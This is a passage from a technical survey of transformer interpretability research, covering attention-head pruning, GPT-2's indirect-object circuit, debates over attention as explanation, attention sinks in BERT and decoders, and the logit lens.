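Michel and colleagues could remove about 20 per cent of the heads from the translation model and 40 per cent from BERT before performance suffered noticeably, and beyond that it fell steeply. Voita and colleagues removed 79 per cent of their encoder's heads. The figures differ partly because Michel and colleagues' includes cross-attention, but Voita and colleagues' retraining probably explains more of the gap. When Michel and colleagues cut only the encoder's self-attention to a fifth of its heads, the score dropped from 36 to around 30. So a trained network makes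 some use of many more heads than it needs, but can manage with few of them if it is retrained.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2

Decoder models also have heads that carry grammatical information. Elhage and colleagues mentioned in passing that models slightly larger than their toy ones often have heads that copy some mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps with pronouns and verb endings. The first detailed circuit in a full language model concerned names. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied sentences such as "After Ruth and Peter left the station, Peter lent a coat to", which should continue with "Ruth". One can find the right name by listing the names so far, crossing out any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains.

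The smallest GPT-2 gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3 per cent of such sentences, with an average gap of 3.56. This is a lenient test. The right name gets an average probability of only 49 per cent, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7 per cent accuracy for the same model, probably because its test required the right name to be the top prediction.

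Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with a technique that they named path patching. They ran the model on one sentence but replaced what a chosen head sends along one route, for instance to the queries of a later head, with what it sends when the sentence contains three unrelated names. If the gap between the logits shrinks, that route matters. The three main groups of heads work in this order:

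1. At the second "Peter", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "Peter" and write its position into the residual stream. Some induction heads, fed by previous-token heads, contribute the same signal by attending to the word after the first "Peter".
2. At the last word, "to", what Wang and colleagues call S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend to the second "Peter", with an average weight of 0.51. They copy the signal into the stream at "to", where it alters the queries of later heads so that these attend less to "Peter".
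3. Also at "to", name-mover heads attend to the names in the sentence, now mostly to "Ruth", and copy what they attend to into the output. The average weight on the right name is 0.59.

The signal in the second step has two parts, the name to avoid and the position to avoid. Experiments that reversed one part at a time showed that position matters more. To test the copying in the third step, Wang and colleagues multiplied each name's vector by a name-mover head's value and output matrices and then by the unembedding. The name was among the top five tokens in more than 95 per cent of cases, compared with under 20 per cent for an average head.

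Removing all three name-mover heads at once reduced the logit gap by only 5 per cent, because eight other heads, most of which had contributed little before, took over the copying. Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, had made the model robust to such losses. They also found two heads that attend to the right name but lower its logit, which may keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

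The full circuit has 26 heads. With every other head held at its average output, it preserved 87 per cent of the logit gap. This figure alone is not decisive, because a smaller version without the backup and negative heads came even closer to the full model. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same heads from both the circuit and the model and checked whether the two still agreed. The full circuit passed this test when the removed heads were random or formed one of the groups, but the smaller version failed it. However, a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal made the logit gaps of the full circuit and the model differ by up to 3.09, nearly as much as the original gap. The analysis also left the feed-forward layers intact and did not explain them, although the model fails the task if all of them except the first are removed.

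Under this explanation, GPT-2 relies on repetition to identify which name to avoid, so repeating the correct name should cause errors. Adding another mention of "Ruth", the correct name, in an extra sentence made GPT-2 prefer the wrong name in 23 per cent of cases, compared with 0.4 per cent after an extra mention of "Peter".

### BERT's coreference head and GPT-2's name heads

The BERT head and the GPT-2 circuit both link names and other mentions across a sentence, but they seem to do so in different ways. The duplicate-token heads are the GPT-2 heads most similar to BERT's. They attend from one mention of Peter to an earlier mention of the same Peter, which is a correct coreference link. But they also attend to earlier copies in a string of random tokens, so they appear to match identical tokens rather than track who is being mentioned. BERT's head finds the right antecedent for 64 per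 cent of pronouns, compared with 47 per cent for word matching, so it must draw on more than identical words.

Name-mover heads look like coreference heads in an attention plot because they link a late position to an earlier name, but they do a different job. At "to", the head attends to "Ruth" because that name is about to become the next word, not because "to" refers to her. BERT's coreference head could at most play a comparable role when a name is masked. Clark and colleagues did not test this, because they measured where the head attends, not what it adds to the residual stream.

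Both communities found that individual heads specialise in links between mentions. The circuits study shows what happens to the information and how it affects the output, but only for one sentence pattern built from 15 templates. The BERT study covers natural text with pronouns and paraphrases, but offers no causal evidence. The closest match, between BERT's head and the duplicate-token heads, is only in their attention patterns.

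### Whether attention weights explain predictions

Researchers already disagreed about how much one can conclude from attention patterns. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and then averaged the resulting vectors using attention weights. They reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

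Jain and Wallace found that attention weights did not reliably agree with gradient measures of a word's importance, and that changing the weights did not reliably change the prediction. On film reviews, the rank correlation between a word's attention and the gradient of the output with respect to that word was about 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. On one set of newsgroup posts, it was about 0.1. For one negative review, the network attended strongly to "waste", but the prediction stayed the same when Jain and Wallace substituted weights that favoured "was".

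In *Attention is not not Explanation*, a reply to Jain and Wallace, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the weak correlations but not the argument from alternative weights. A trained network computes its attention with parameters that it learned together with all its others, whereas Jain and Wallace had altered the weights for each text separately, with no model that would produce them. Finding another explanation also doesn't show that the first one is wrong. On some of the data sets, attention was barely needed. Giving all words equal weight lowered the score on one news task only from 0.964 to 0.960.

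Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave the learned weights to a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. On hospital records of possible diabetes patients, its score rose from 0.40 with equal weights to 0.75 with the learned ones. Adversarial weights, taken from a model trained to attend differently while making similar predictions, gave only 0.50. On one of the four tasks, though, the adversarial weights did as well as the original ones. Attention weights therefore usually carry information about which words matter, but they aren't the only possible explanation of a prediction.

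This work all concerned recurrent networks with a single attention layer, but one of Jain and Wallace's comparisons suggests why the problem carries over to transformers. When they replaced the recurrent part with one that processes each word separately, the correlation on film reviews rose to about 0.65. In a recurrent network, the vector at "was" also contains information about the words around it, so attention to "was" may be a way to use "waste". After the first layer, a transformer's vectors also contain information from other positions.

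Elhage and colleagues made this point more precise for models without feed-forward layers. One can take a head's attention pattern at face value if the head acts alone, but the pattern is misleading when heads compose, as a previous-token head and an induction head do.

The indirect-object circuit has clearer examples. S-inhibition heads favour "Ruth" as the next word by changing the queries of the name-movers. But they attend to "Peter", so anyone reading the plot would assume that they favour "Peter". Composition is not the only source of error. Negative heads attend to "Ruth" just as name-movers do, but they make "Ruth" less likely, and this is visible only in their value and output matrices.

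More recent work has remained cautious. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined a language model told not to use a certain word and found nearly the same attention to the instruction whether or not the model obeyed. That result averages over all heads, so it could hide a difference in a few specialised ones. In circuits research, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) developed a method to explain attention patterns themselves by breaking them down into interactions between features.

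### Grammar in training and at test time

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT models from scratch and applied Clark and colleagues' scoring method throughout training. Attention to grammatical relations rose sharply during a steep drop in the loss between roughly 20,000 and 30,000 training steps, then levelled off. This jump resembles the sudden appearance of induction heads in decoders. Soon afterwards, the models improved abruptly on BLiMP, which tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical counterpart. If syntactic heads matter, preventing them from forming should harm a model's grammar.

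Chen and colleagues then added a term to the loss that penalises attention between grammatically related words:

$$L = L_{\text{masked words}} + \lambda \sum_{i} \sum_{j \in D(i)} \gamma(i,j)$$

Here $D(i)$ is the set of words that depend on word $i$, and $\gamma(i,j)$ is the largest attention weight between words $i$ and $j$. A negative $\lambda$ rewards attention between a word and its dependents. The table shows the results after 100,000 steps.

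| Syntactic attention | Loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

When syntactic attention was suppressed, neither sudden change occurred and grammatical accuracy fell. Accuracy was still above the 0.50 expected from guessing, so the model had learned a good deal of grammar in some other way. Rewarding syntactic attention did not improve grammatical accuracy and made the model much worse at language modeling. Suppressing it briefly early in training helped a little, though the advantage faded with longer training. Chen and colleagues took the benefit as a sign that syntactic attention competes with another useful strategy. Suppressing it for too long prevented the later jump altogether.

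This is stronger evidence than pruning a finished model, since it shows that BERT normally acquires grammar through syntactic attention. But the penalty also makes it harder for the model to use some of the most informative words in the sentence for any purpose, which could hurt its grammar even if specialised heads were unimportant. Chen and colleagues also found no correlation between syntactic attention and ability among models that differed only in their random starting point.

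For decoders, the most direct test so far gave a less favourable result. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) tested four heads in the smallest GPT-2. Ryu and Lewis (2021) had used Voita and colleagues' criterion to identify these heads as attending from verbs to their subjects. In sentences such as "The flower by the bed is", Timkey and Linzen forced all four heads to attend from the verb only to the wrong noun, "bed". If the model relies on these heads to identify the subject, it should then prefer "made" to "blooming" as the next word.

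Let $P$ be the probability of "blooming" when the choice is between those two words. Timkey and Linzen placed it on a scale set by two simpler sentences, "The flower is" and "The bed is":

$$\sigma = \frac{P - P_{\text{bed}}}{P_{\text{flower}} - P_{\text{bed}}}$$

A value of 1 means that the model behaves as though the flower were the only noun, and 0 as though the bed were. The average fell from 0.94 in the intact model to 0.72 after the intervention, so GPT-2 still mostly treated the flower as the subject. The effect was not reliably larger than that of the same intervention on four random heads, which had a larger effect in 12 per cent of resampled comparisons. On a second measure, which covers the whole distribution over next words, random heads had a larger effect in only 3.5 per cent of comparisons, just low enough for the difference to count as significant.

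The experiment covers one small model, one construction and 48 sentences. Its result fits what Michel and colleagues and Wang and colleagues saw when they removed heads, because information about the subject may reach the prediction by other routes, some of which may not involve attention at the verb. *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (2026) switched off components one at a time in a language model that was converting sentences from one grammatical form to another. The feed-forward layers accounted for 65 per cent of the total effect and attention for 35. These percentages are rough, because switching off one component at a time misses any contribution that other components can replace.

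Timkey and Linzen also raise the possibility that GPT-2 needed the subject heads while it was learning grammar but no longer needs them. That would reconcile their result with Chen and colleagues' finding in BERT. OpenAI did not release the intermediate versions of GPT-2 needed to test this, so Timkey and Linzen suggest repeating the experiment on Pythia, a family of decoder models whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training.

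## Attention paid to tokens that carry no content

BERT's direct-object head attends from a direct object to its verb. When a sentence has no direct object, as in "The old map tore", the head's weights must still add up to one, and most of its attention goes to [SEP], the token that closes each passage. In decoder models, this kind of leftover attention mostly goes to the first token. NLP and circuits researchers both came to interpret this as a way for a head to do nothing. Since 2023, several groups have tested the idea by altering the softmax, adding gates to heads or supplying a token to receive this attention.

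### A large weight on a short vector

A head adds $\sum_j a_{ij} f(x_j)$ to the residual stream at position $i$, where $f(x_j) = W_O W_V x_j$ is the vector it would add if all its attention went to token $j$. Suppose a head divides its attention between three tokens, and let the vectors have only two coordinates:

| Token | Weight | $f(x_j)$ | Weight times $f(x_j)$ | Length of the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
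| [SEP] | 0.90 | (0.02, −0.01) | (0.018, −0.009) | 0.02 |
| "old" | 0.06 | (1, 2) | (0.06, 0.12) | 0.13 |
| "map" | 0.04 | (3, −1) | (0.12, −0.04) | 0.13 |

The sum is (0.198, 0.071), with length 0.21. [SEP] receives 90 per cent of the attention but contributes the least to it. Without [SEP], the same scores would give weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the head would add (1.8, 0.8), with length 1.97. If the residual-stream vector has length 20, the head changes it by about 1 per cent with [SEP] and about 10 per cent without it.

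The attention weight on [SEP] has a small direct effect, through [SEP]'s own vector, and a large indirect effect, because it leaves less weight for the other tokens. Some experiments measure only one of these effects, so their results can seem to contradict each other.

### The separator token in BERT

In Clark and colleagues' sample of Wikipedia text, more than half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 went to [SEP]. Most passages were 128 tokens long and contained [SEP] twice, so it would have received about 1/64 of the attention if attention were spread evenly. Heads in the early layers attended heavily to [CLS] instead, and heads in the last layers to full stops and commas. [CLS] and [SEP] appear in every input and are never masked during training, and full stops and commas are the most common other tokens apart from "the". A second version of BERT showed a similar pattern, so it is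 probably not an accident of one training run.

More than 90 per cent of the attention from [SEP] went to [SEP] itself or to the other [SEP]. This suggests that [SEP] does not gather a summary of the passage for other heads to use. If it did, heads should attend widely from [SEP] across the passage.

Clark and colleagues based a different explanation on the direct-object head, which mostly attended to [SEP] from words other than nouns. They speculated that attention to [SEP] is a no-op, a programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing, and that heads use it when their function does not apply.

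To test this, they calculated how strongly BERT's loss responds to a small change in each attention weight. From layer 5 on, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, the gradients for that attention were very small. The reason is visible in the formula for the gradient. If $y_i$ is the head's output at position $i$, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_{ij}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_i} \cdot f(x_j)$$

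and a short $f(x_j)$ makes the product small. Clark and colleagues concluded that attending more or less to [SEP] does not substantially change BERT's output. That goes a little too far, because this gradient holds all the other weights constant. In a working model, any extra weight on [SEP] comes out of the weight on other tokens. The test therefore shows that [SEP]'s direct effect is small, and leaves the indirect effect unmeasured.

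### Multiplying the weight by the length

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) pointed out that earlier studies had looked only at attention weights, which are one of the two factors in a head's output. They proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector, $\lVert a_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$, instead. In the data that Clark and colleagues had used, [CLS], [SEP] and punctuation had very large weights, but the weighted vectors from these tokens were generally short.

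For [SEP], the attention weight and the length of $f(x_j)$ had a rank correlation of −0.69, so heads that attended to it more tended to have a shorter vector for it. The correlation was −0.34 for [CLS], −0.25 for full stops and commas, and −0.06 for all other tokens. These results provided evidence, which the no-op explanation had lacked, that heads collect little information from [SEP] even when they attend to it heavily.

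By the same measure, rarer ordinary words had longer vectors but received hardly any more attention. A word's frequency rank had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the length of its vector and 0.06 with the attention it received. BERT thus seems to reduce the influence of common words by giving them shorter vectors, which an attention plot does not show. Length is still an incomplete measure of influence, because two long vectors can cancel when the head adds them, and a short one may matter if later layers are sensitive to its direction.

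Elhage and colleagues used nearly the same measure a year later, and noted that Kobayashi and colleagues had recently introduced it too. Their interactive plots multiply each attention weight by the length of the value vector, though they take that length before the output matrix rather than after it. They gave the same reason, which is that heads sometimes use certain tokens as "a kind of default or resting position" when nothing matches, and the value vectors there are small. Their induction heads use the start token this way. It is unclear from their brief mention of the earlier paper whether they borrowed the method or developed it separately.

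Elhage and colleagues were not the first to notice the pattern in decoders. In 2019, Vig and Belinkov had already described it in a paper on attention in GPT-2 and called it "null attention", as Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) note in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*

### What happens when the first token disappears

The now common term "attention sink" came from work on an engineering problem. A decoder that generates a long text stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so its memory use keeps growing. Keeping only the most recent keys and values limits this growth, but Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found that performance collapses as soon as those of the first few tokens are discarded.

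They measured the collapse by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. On a book of 65,000 tokens, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when it kept only the latest 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 when it kept the first four and the latest 1,020. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their content made little difference.

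Xiao and colleagues explained the collapse by the softmax. If the first token has weight $s$ and disappears, the softmax divides by a smaller total, and every remaining weight grows by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

In Llama-2-7B, the 4,096th token often gave more than half of its attention to the first token in every layer except the bottom two. If the first token were discarded, a head that had given it 80 per cent of its attention would attend to everything else five times as strongly. The three-token example changed in the same way when [SEP] was absent. This also reconciles the result with the tiny gradients in BERT, which measured only the direct effect of attention to a sink. Discarding the token removes the indirect effect as well.

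Losing the initial tokens hurt some models much more than others. Falcon-7B had a perplexity of 17.90 with no initial tokens and 12.12 with one. Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 3,360 with none and 11.88 with one, and it needed four to reach 9.59. Xiao and colleagues suggested that Llama-2 uses several tokens as sinks because its training texts did not consistently begin with the same token.

### Massive activations

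In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2025) made the pattern easier to compare between models by counting a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 30 per cent of its attention on average. By this measure, 99 per cent of the heads in Llama-3-8B had a sink on ordinary text and 91 per cent had one on random tokens. Even a Pythia model with 14 million parameters had some heads with sinks.

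They then trained their own models, which had about 60 million parameters excluding embeddings. Sinks appeared between 1,000 and 2,000 steps into a run of 20,000 and became more common afterwards. They did not appear when the researchers trained on far less text. The models therefore learn sinks during training. When the researchers put the same token in second or third position in every training sequence, the sink formed there instead of on the first token.

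Attention sinks in trained decoders usually occur with what Sun and colleagues (2024) named massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates of the residual stream at the sink token. In Llama-3-8B, the first token's residual stream vector is much longer than any other token's from about the second layer on, but its keys and values are much shorter than average.

Layer normalisation accounts for part of this puzzle. Before each attention layer, it divides the vector by its overall size, which leaves the few huge coordinates prominent and shrinks the rest almost to nothing. The first token therefore enters every later layer pointing in a distinctive direction. How much attention it gets depends on the product

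$$q_i \cdot k_1 = \lVert q_i \rVert\, \lVert k_1 \rVert \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between query and key. Gu and colleagues found that the small angle makes the score high even though the key is short. The value vector can stay short at the same time, because different matrices produce keys and values.

### How a decoder recognises its first token

Many current decoders do not add a position vector to the residual stream, and some have no special start token. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, proposed that such models identify the first token by a side effect of the causal mask. Their circuit takes two layers:

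1. In the first layer, the first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output is a single value vector. At every later position, the output is an average of several.
2. Averaging different vectors makes the result shorter and less consistent in direction. The first token's output therefore stands out, whatever the token is.
3. The feed-forward layers of the first two layers respond to this difference and add a very long vector in a fixed direction. Heads in later layers can attend to that direction.

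A simplified model shows why averaging shortens the output. Let every value vector have length 1 and the same cosine $\rho$ with one shared direction, and let them otherwise point in random directions. The expected squared length of a head's output is then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y_i \rVert^2 = \rho^2 + (1-\rho^2)\sum_j a_{ij}^2$$

At the first position, the only attention weight is 1, so the squared length is 1. At a position that attends equally to ten tokens, the sum of the squared weights is 0.1, and if $\rho^2$ is 0.3, the squared length is 0.37. In Llama-3.1-8B, the measured length of the first layer's attention output fell from 0.87 at the first position to 0.59 at the 65th.

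Peng and colleagues also cite causal evidence from Li and colleagues (2026), who turned a token in the middle of a text into a sink by blocking it from attending to anything before it. Increasing the variance of a token's attention output also produced a sink, but just making its vector longer did not.

An earlier observation by Gu and colleagues fits this circuit. When a text consisted of one repeated token, Llama and Mistral models had no first-token sink. Averaging identical vectors changes nothing, so the first position no longer stands out. GPT-2 XL still had sinks in 62 per cent of its heads on such texts, presumably because it learned a separate vector for each position, which still distinguishes the first. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) is a separate circuit study of the GPT-2 family.

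Removing the start token tests more directly whether a model's sinks depend on position or on that particular token. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of heads with a sink fell only from 94 to 89 per cent, and from the third layer on it did not change. In Mistral-7B it fell from 87 to 2 per cent, so its sinks seem to depend on the token itself. Peng and colleagues attribute this to training with a sliding window, in which later tokens cannot attend back to the start. That may not be the whole reason, because Gu and colleagues still found sinks on the first token in small models trained with sliding windows, even without a start token.

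### Changing the softmax

If heads attend to a sink only because their attention weights must sum to one, removing that requirement should remove the sink. Giving heads another place to put unneeded attention should also stop them from attending to the first token. Gu and colleagues tested both predictions by training models that differed only in their form of attention.

| Attention | Heads with a sink on the added key (%) | Heads with a sink on the first token (%) | Loss |
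|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | no added key | 18.2 | 3.73 |
| Learned sink token before the text | 74.1 | 0.0 | 3.72 |
| Learned extra key, value fixed at zero | 73.3 | 0.0 | 3.72 |
| Learned extra value, no extra key | no added key | 17.5 | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid, weights need not add up to one | no added key | 0.4 | 3.70 |
| Sigmoid, weights scaled to add up to one | no added key | 30.2 | 3.74 |

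The third row is strong evidence for the no-op explanation. An extra key that belongs to no token and has a value of zero cannot pass on any information, yet most heads came to attend to it heavily, and the sink on the first token disappeared. The last two rows show that the sinks depend on the softmax forcing the weights to add up to one. A sigmoid gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the others, so a head can give every token almost no weight. The sinks vanished with the sigmoid but came back when the researchers rescaled its weights to add up to one.

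Gu and colleagues also varied the value vector attached to the extra key. If a sink has to contribute nothing to a head's output, a long value vector should make the key useless as a sink. With a fixed vector of length 20, the share of heads using the extra key as a sink fell from 73 to 2 per cent, and the first-token sink returned in 26 per cent of heads.

In models with a billion parameters, sigmoid attention reduced the share of heads with a sink from 45 to 2 per cent, while the loss rose slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10. Neither the sigmoid models without rescaling nor the models with a learned extra key had massive activations, although heads in the latter could still use the extra key as a sink. Massive activations therefore seem to be how an ordinary decoder turns one of its tokens into a sink, and a model with a built-in sink does not need them.

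Xiao and colleagues had tried a simpler change, adding 1 to the bottom of the softmax:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{1 + \sum_m e^{s_{im}}}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the score between positions $i$ and $j$. This is equivalent to adding a token whose key and value are both zero. It worked less well than a learned sink token in models with 160 million parameters. When the models kept only the first token and the most recent 1,023, perplexity was 18.49 with the ordinary softmax, 19.90 with the added 1 and 18.01 with a learned sink. Keeping more initial tokens improved the first two but not the third.

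The likely reason is that the added 1 corresponds to a score fixed at zero. A head can place most of its attention there only if its scores for all the real tokens are well below zero, whereas a learned key can itself get a high score.

### Adding a gate

Another remedy keeps the softmax unchanged and multiplies the head's output by a gate that depends on the current token. When the gate is close to zero, the head produces almost no output wherever it attends, which removes the reason for a sink, as *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) explains.

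Peng and colleagues compared gated attention with the opposite strategy, which they call force-sink masking, in models with about a billion parameters, each trained on 20 billion tokens. Force-sink masking reserves a few coordinates of the residual stream for the first token, which can use no others, so every layer can easily recognise that token. To keep the comparison fair, they gave the models without gates an equal number of extra parameters elsewhere.

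At the lowest of three learning rates, 54 per cent of heads in the ordinary model had a sink, compared with less than 1 per cent in the gated model and 71 per cent in the model with a forced sink. Adding gates and forcing a sink each improved the average score on standard benchmarks by about two points at all three learning rates. A model evidently benefits from a reliable way to switch heads off, and it matters little whether that is a gate or a sink. With five times as much training data, the advantage of gates shrank, while the forced sink remained effective.

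Peng and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that a higher sink rate goes with better performance in comparable settings, but their own results do not consistently support it. The gated models did well with almost no sinks. At one learning rate, a third method that changed only the training loss reduced the share of heads with a sink by 13 percentage points and slightly raised the average score.

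### Protection against mixing

Sinks may let individual heads do nothing, but that does not explain why a network benefits from so many idle heads. In Llama-3.1-405B, 78 per cent of heads give the first token more than 80 per cent of their attention. Barbero and colleagues argue that idle heads prevent over-mixing. Every attention layer averages information from different positions, and after many layers the vectors may become too similar to tell apart.

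They measured mixing by how much the final vector at position $j$ changes when the initial vector at position $i$ changes slightly, and proved an upper limit on it:

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial x_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \;\le\; C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \bar a^{(L)}_{j,k_{L-1}} \cdots\; \bar a^{(1)}_{k_1,i}$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $C$ is a constant that limits how much any layer can amplify a change, and each $\bar a$ is the sum of the heads' attention weights between two positions, plus a term for the residual connection when the two positions are the same. A change can spread along any path from $i$ to $j$, and its strength along a path depends on the product of the weights. If sinks take 80 per cent of the attention in every layer, each step between two other tokens has a fifth of the weight it would otherwise have, so a path with three such steps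 has 1/125 of the weight.

To see this in a trained model, Barbero and colleagues changed a single word in Gemma 7B's input, for example "greatest" to "best". The change affected other positions much more when they also removed the start token. However, removing the start token can break a model in other ways, which weakens this evidence. In a small model they had trained with a start token always in the first position, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

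Their explanation also predicts that sinks should be stronger in models trained on longer texts, and an experiment supported this. Among models with 120 million parameters, all trained on five billion tokens, sinks were almost absent when the training sequences were 128 tokens long and much more common when they were longer. The models reached similar losses, so those trained on short sequences did well enough without sinks.

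Evidence is mixed for the prediction that larger models have stronger sinks. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads giving more than 80 per cent of their attention to the first token rose from 46 per cent at 8 billion parameters to 73 per cent at 70 billion. But Gu and colleagues, using their lower threshold of 30 per cent, compared model sizes within five families and found such a trend only in Pythia.

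A result from Mistral-7B also complicates the over-mixing explanation. When Peng and colleagues removed the model's start token, nearly all its first-token sinks disappeared, yet its loss fell slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39. But their texts were at most 64 tokens long, and over-mixing should be worst in long texts. The experiments with altered softmax do not count against over-mixing either, since a sigmoid or a gate can also keep a head from mixing. Over-mixing is therefore a plausible reason why networks need many idle heads, especially with long texts, but there is much stronger evidence that heads use sinks to become idle.

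### Whether [SEP] and the first token are the same kind of sink

Xiao and colleagues argued that all transformers have attention sinks because all of them use the softmax. In an appendix, they plotted BERT's attention for one sentence and presented the high weights on [SEP] as their own finding, four years after Clark and colleagues had reported the same pattern.

The match in function is close. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and to the start token otherwise. Of the tokens they plotted, the apostrophe had the longest value vector and the start token the shortest. BERT's direct-object head behaves the same way, but it attends to a verb instead of an apostrophe and to [SEP] instead of the start token.

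However, the two kinds of model cannot build their sinks in the same way. The circuit that Peng and colleagues traced depends on the first token in a decoder attending only to itself. In BERT every token can attend to every other, so no position is set apart this way. BERT presumably recognises [SEP] by its embedding, much as Mistral seems to recognise its start token.

Diffusion language models also attend in both directions, but they generate text by filling in masked tokens over several rounds. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that their sinks move around and often fall on mask tokens or white space. As in other decoders, the sink has the smallest norm of all the tokens. Giving these models a sink token in a fixed position consistently improved their performance. Sinks can therefore develop without a causal mask or a separator, which supports the view that the softmax is the common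 cause.

What a sink can contain may also differ. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* describes a rival interpretation, in which a model stores information in the sink to retrieve later. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, likewise cites a recent analysis according to which sinks encode global information that shapes the output.

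In a decoder with a fixed start token, this storage cannot hold anything about the particular text because, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out, attention never updates the first token with information from other tokens. Its vector can still act as a constant that heads add when they are inactive. A sink at a later position, or one in a model that attends in both directions, could hold a summary of the input. In vision transformers, Darcet and colleagues found that some background patches that attract heavy attention store information about the whole image. [SEP] could in principle do the same in BERT, but its attention goes almost entirely to [SEP] tokens, and heads take very little information from [SEP].

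## Reading intermediate layers in the output vocabulary

Attention weights and vector lengths show where a head takes information from and how much it adds to the residual stream, but not what the information is. One way to find out is to apply the unembedding, the model's output matrix, at an intermediate layer and list the tokens that score highest. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020) described this method, the logit lens, in *interpreting GPT* after trying it on GPT-2. The lists are often surprisingly sensible, and much of the later work has tried to establish when they are reliable.

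### How the logit lens works

Let $x^{(\ell)}$ be the residual stream at one position after layer $\ell$. The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation to it, multiplies by the unembedding and takes the softmax:

$$p^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(x^{(\ell)})\big)$$

In a model with $L$ layers, each of which adds an update $F_k$, the final vector is

$$x^{(L)} = x^{(\ell)} + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k$$

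Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens gives the prediction the model would make if the updates from all later layers were set to zero.

Suppose that the model reading "The keys to the cabinet" again has a residual stream with two coordinates and a vocabulary of three words. At "cabinet", the stream is (7, −1) after some middle layer. A later head adds (0, 8), which encodes that "keys" is plural, so the final vector is (7, 7). Normalisation here divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, which is 5 for the middle vector and 7 for the final one.

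| Token | Its row of $W_U$ | Middle logit | Middle probability (%) | Final logit | Final probability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "are" | (2, 1) | 2.6 | 40 | 3 | 88 |
| "is" | (2, −1) | 3.0 | 60 | 1 | 12 |
| "wood" | (−2, 0) | −2.8 | under 1 | −2 | under 1 |

In the middle layer, the top token is "is", which has the right part of speech but agrees with the wrong noun. The later head corrects the agreement.

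A real model's middle layers need not be readable in this way. Each layer could rotate its input vectors, and the last layer could undo all the rotations. The predictions would stay the same, but the lens would produce nonsense. nostalgebraist offered two reasons why this does not happen. Each layer adds its output to its input, so the coordinates stay the same unless training changes them. Training also usually penalises the squares of the weights, which favours many small changes over one big one. A change of size $c$ adds $c^2$ to the penalty if one layer makes it, but only $n(c/n)^2 = c^2/n$ if $n$ layers share it equally.

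nostalgebraist tried the method on the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, using the abstract of the paper that introduced GPT-3. In most cases, the token that the model finally ranked first was already near the top of the list by the middle layers. Earlier top tokens were often wrong but reasonable. After "an aut", the top token was "oreceptor" for a while before it became "oregressive".

GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so applying the lens before the first layer returns roughly the input token. After one layer, the distribution already looked more like the final output than the input, and the input token seemed to have vanished. When readers questioned the measure used for this comparison, nostalgebraist added another and found that the input token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high in a vocabulary of about 50,000.

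One test text repeated a phrase containing the rare word "plasma". When the word was due again, it reached the top of the list of predicted tokens only in the very last layers, although GPT-2 had clearly preserved information about it at its first occurrence. A token's absence from the top of the list therefore does not mean that the model lacks the information. nostalgebraist chose the word "lens" partly because the method shows only some of what is in the vectors.

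### Earlier ways to predict from a middle layer

nostalgebraist had not seen anyone else report this observation, but predicting from a middle layer was not a new idea. In 2016, Alain and Bengio trained a separate classifier on each layer of image networks. NLP researchers later used the same arrangement to save computing time. In 2019, Elbayad and colleagues trained translation models with an output classifier at every decoder layer, so that the model could stop early on easy words. On one German–English data set, this matched an ordinary transformer while using less than a quarter of the decoder layers. DeeBERT, which Xin and colleagues published in 2020, did much the same for text classification by adding classifiers between BERT's layers.

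These early-exit models have readable middle layers because their developers trained them to. They can't show whether an ordinary model has them too.

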